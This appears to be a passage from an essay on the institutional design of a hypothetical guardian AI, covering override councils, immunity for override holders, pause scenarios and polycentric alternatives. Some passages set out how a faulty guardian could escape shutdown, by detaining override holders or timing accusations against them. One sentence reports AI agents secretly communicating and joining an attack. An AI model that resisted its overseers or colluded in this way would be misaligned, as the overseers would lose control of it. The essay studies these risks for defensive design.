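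A second AI system could handle unfamiliar attacks better, but it would have to be powerful enough to take over enforcement, so the communities would need a way to override it too. It might also share the guardian's mistakes.

Human forces can act without either machine and can refuse an order that looks wrong. But they are slower, and the federation would have to train and pay them through years when the guardian left them little to do. Whoever commanded them during a pause might also be tempted to keep control, as Sulla was. If each community sent the same number of soldiers, two-thirds would come from the eight allies.

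For a three-day pause, locked depots are probably the best of these, because nobody has to make a difficult judgement. A pause of several weeks would need people as well, since an alliance would have time to find a way around the locks.

### May the guardian arrest an override holder?

Suppose the guardian discovers that a council member is hiding weapons for the eight. If it may not act against her, she is above the law. If it may act against her, a faulty guardian could disable the council's check on it by accusing the members who were about to pause it.

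A guardian AI could make itself much harder to stop without arresting most of the nine people who can vote to suspend it. Five of the nine must agree. If each independently judges correctly nine times in ten, the chance of a missed stop is 0.09%. If the AI detained three of them, five of the remaining six would have to agree, and the chance would rise to 11%.

Immunity could instead cover only the act of overriding. The guardian could not punish a member for signing a pause, or stop her from meeting the others, examining evidence or using her key. She would still be liable for hiding weapons or taking bribes. American law draws a similar line for members of Congress, who cannot be sued or prosecuted for their votes. In *United States v. Brewster* (1972), the Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to charge a former senator with taking a bribe, because proving that he had accepted the money did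 not require examining how he voted.

Someone still has to decide which side of the line an act falls on, and it should not be the guardian. The guardian could stop a member who was attacking somebody, but it would have to hand her over to human police at once, and a judge would decide whether to detain her. While in custody, she would keep her key until the communities replaced her. A guilty member could therefore cast a few more corrupt votes, but a false accusation would no longer remove an honest member.

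The guardian could also time a true accusation to suit itself. It might know for a year that a member had taken a bribe, and reveal it on the night she planned to vote for a pause. Requiring the guardian to report evidence against holders to the court as soon as it finds any would help, if outsiders could check when it found the evidence.

The court's judges would need the same limited immunity. The communities also hold part of the override, but their immunity should cover only their votes. It would protect a community that votes to extend a pause, but not one that breaks the framework by sending a convoy to the river. With this limit, Hurwicz's circle of guards can include the override holders without letting the guardian dismiss them.

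### The scheme at the laboratory and the river

In case A, the laboratory applies to the duty judge, who can stay the seal on condition that guards search everyone who leaves. The council and the communities do not have to vote that night. In this case, dividing the power is no better than leaving the decision to a court alone, and the result still depends on the judge's legal test and on how quickly she can find a virologist.

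The division matters when the thirty-day stay ends. By then, experts may have shown that the work is harmless. If the guardian withdraws its order, the problem is over. If it doesn't, the seal counts as a protection for the neighboring communities, and cancelling it needs their consent. They may refuse out of fear, even after the other nine have agreed. Letting the court cancel orders that rest on a proven factual error would solve this, but judges could then permanently remove a protection without anyone's vote.

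In case B, the eight have no legal ground for a stay. They are one vote short of removing the river's protection, and the neighbour would refuse consent anyway. But they chose six of the nine council members, so they can get a general pause. They also have enough votes for the first two extensions, which could keep the guardian off for 31 days in total. The third extension needs nine votes and would fail.

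The court can end the pause much sooner if the council has no evidence of a fault. Until the court ends it, the neighbour depends on the locked depots. Requiring seven signatures for a pause would stop the council's six allied members from ordering one, but the 5.3% chance of a missed stop would apply to every emergency, including the first. The scheme therefore lets the eight interrupt the guardian and relies on the caretaker to keep them from gaining by it.

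### Two honest mistakes

The eight can still win if the council and the court trust the same false evidence. Suppose the alliance's engineers tamper with the sensors that both bodies rely on:

1. The readings show the guardian steering heavy vehicles towards people's homes. Five council members honestly believe this and order a pause.
2. That night, the readings show gas building up in the alliance's locked depots while repair crews are inside. The judge stays the locks so that the crews can escape.
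3. The convoys drive out. The guardian would normally stop them on the road, but it is paused.
4. Some take the river. Others seize a computer site in one of the two founding communities outside the alliance. The third founder already hosts a site for the eight, so they now control two of the three sites, enough to command every lock in the federation.

Neither mistake alone would have let the convoys reach the river. Locked depots would have kept them from leaving even with the guardian paused, and a running guardian would have stopped them on the way. Nobody took a bribe, and every holder stayed within their powers.

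Rost's warning about checks that fail together applies here, although in this case the checks share the same evidence. The federation could require that, during a pause, someone from outside the alliance inspect a depot in person before a judge unlocks it. But if the gas were real, the crews might die waiting for the inspection.

### Doing without a single guardian

The communities could avoid much of this by not building a single guardian. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argue against centralized protection from dangerous technologies and propose a "mutually-watching system of watchers". Many automated systems would monitor for weapons and take immediate physical action against any among them that malfunctioned. They would reveal what they saw to humans only when it met criteria everyone had agreed on in advance. The design would be open to inspection, and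 all parties would have to deploy it at the same time. Peterson and colleagues treat secure computers as a prerequisite and concede that most of the world's software is far from secure.

The approach fits an argument from polycentric governance, a theory about systems with many centres of authority. Rost says such systems offer diversity, spare capacity and room for experiment, and that a single higher authority would reduce all three. If each of the twelve communities ran its own guardian and could switch off only that one, no override holder could sell another community's protection.

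Suppose any guardian has a 10% chance of a disastrous fault. If one guardian serves all twelve communities, there is a 10% chance that they all suffer. If each community has its own guardian and the faults are independent, there is a 72% chance that at least one community suffers, but almost no chance that all of them do. The average number of communities harmed is 1.2 in both cases. Separate guardians are still safer in one important way, because the communities that escape can help the others recover.

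But faults may not be independent. Perez recounts that before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and set up their own message board. Of these agents, 700 took part in the attack. They all came from one company, so this is weaker evidence about guardians built by rivals.

Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that their watchers would together hold an effective monopoly of force. Somebody would have to define what counted as a malfunction, and if the watchers voted by majority, the eight allies' machines could declare the neighbour's guardian faulty and disable it. Without common enforcement, what happened to the river would depend on alliances. If all communities were equally strong and an attacker needed three times the defender's strength, the neighbour would need two of the three other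 outsiders to help it hold off the eight allies.

The laboratory would be harder still. A neighbouring community's guardian could not seal the laboratory without crossing a border, which might start a war. If that guardian did nothing and the laboratory leaked, having twelve separate guardians would not confine the disease to one community.
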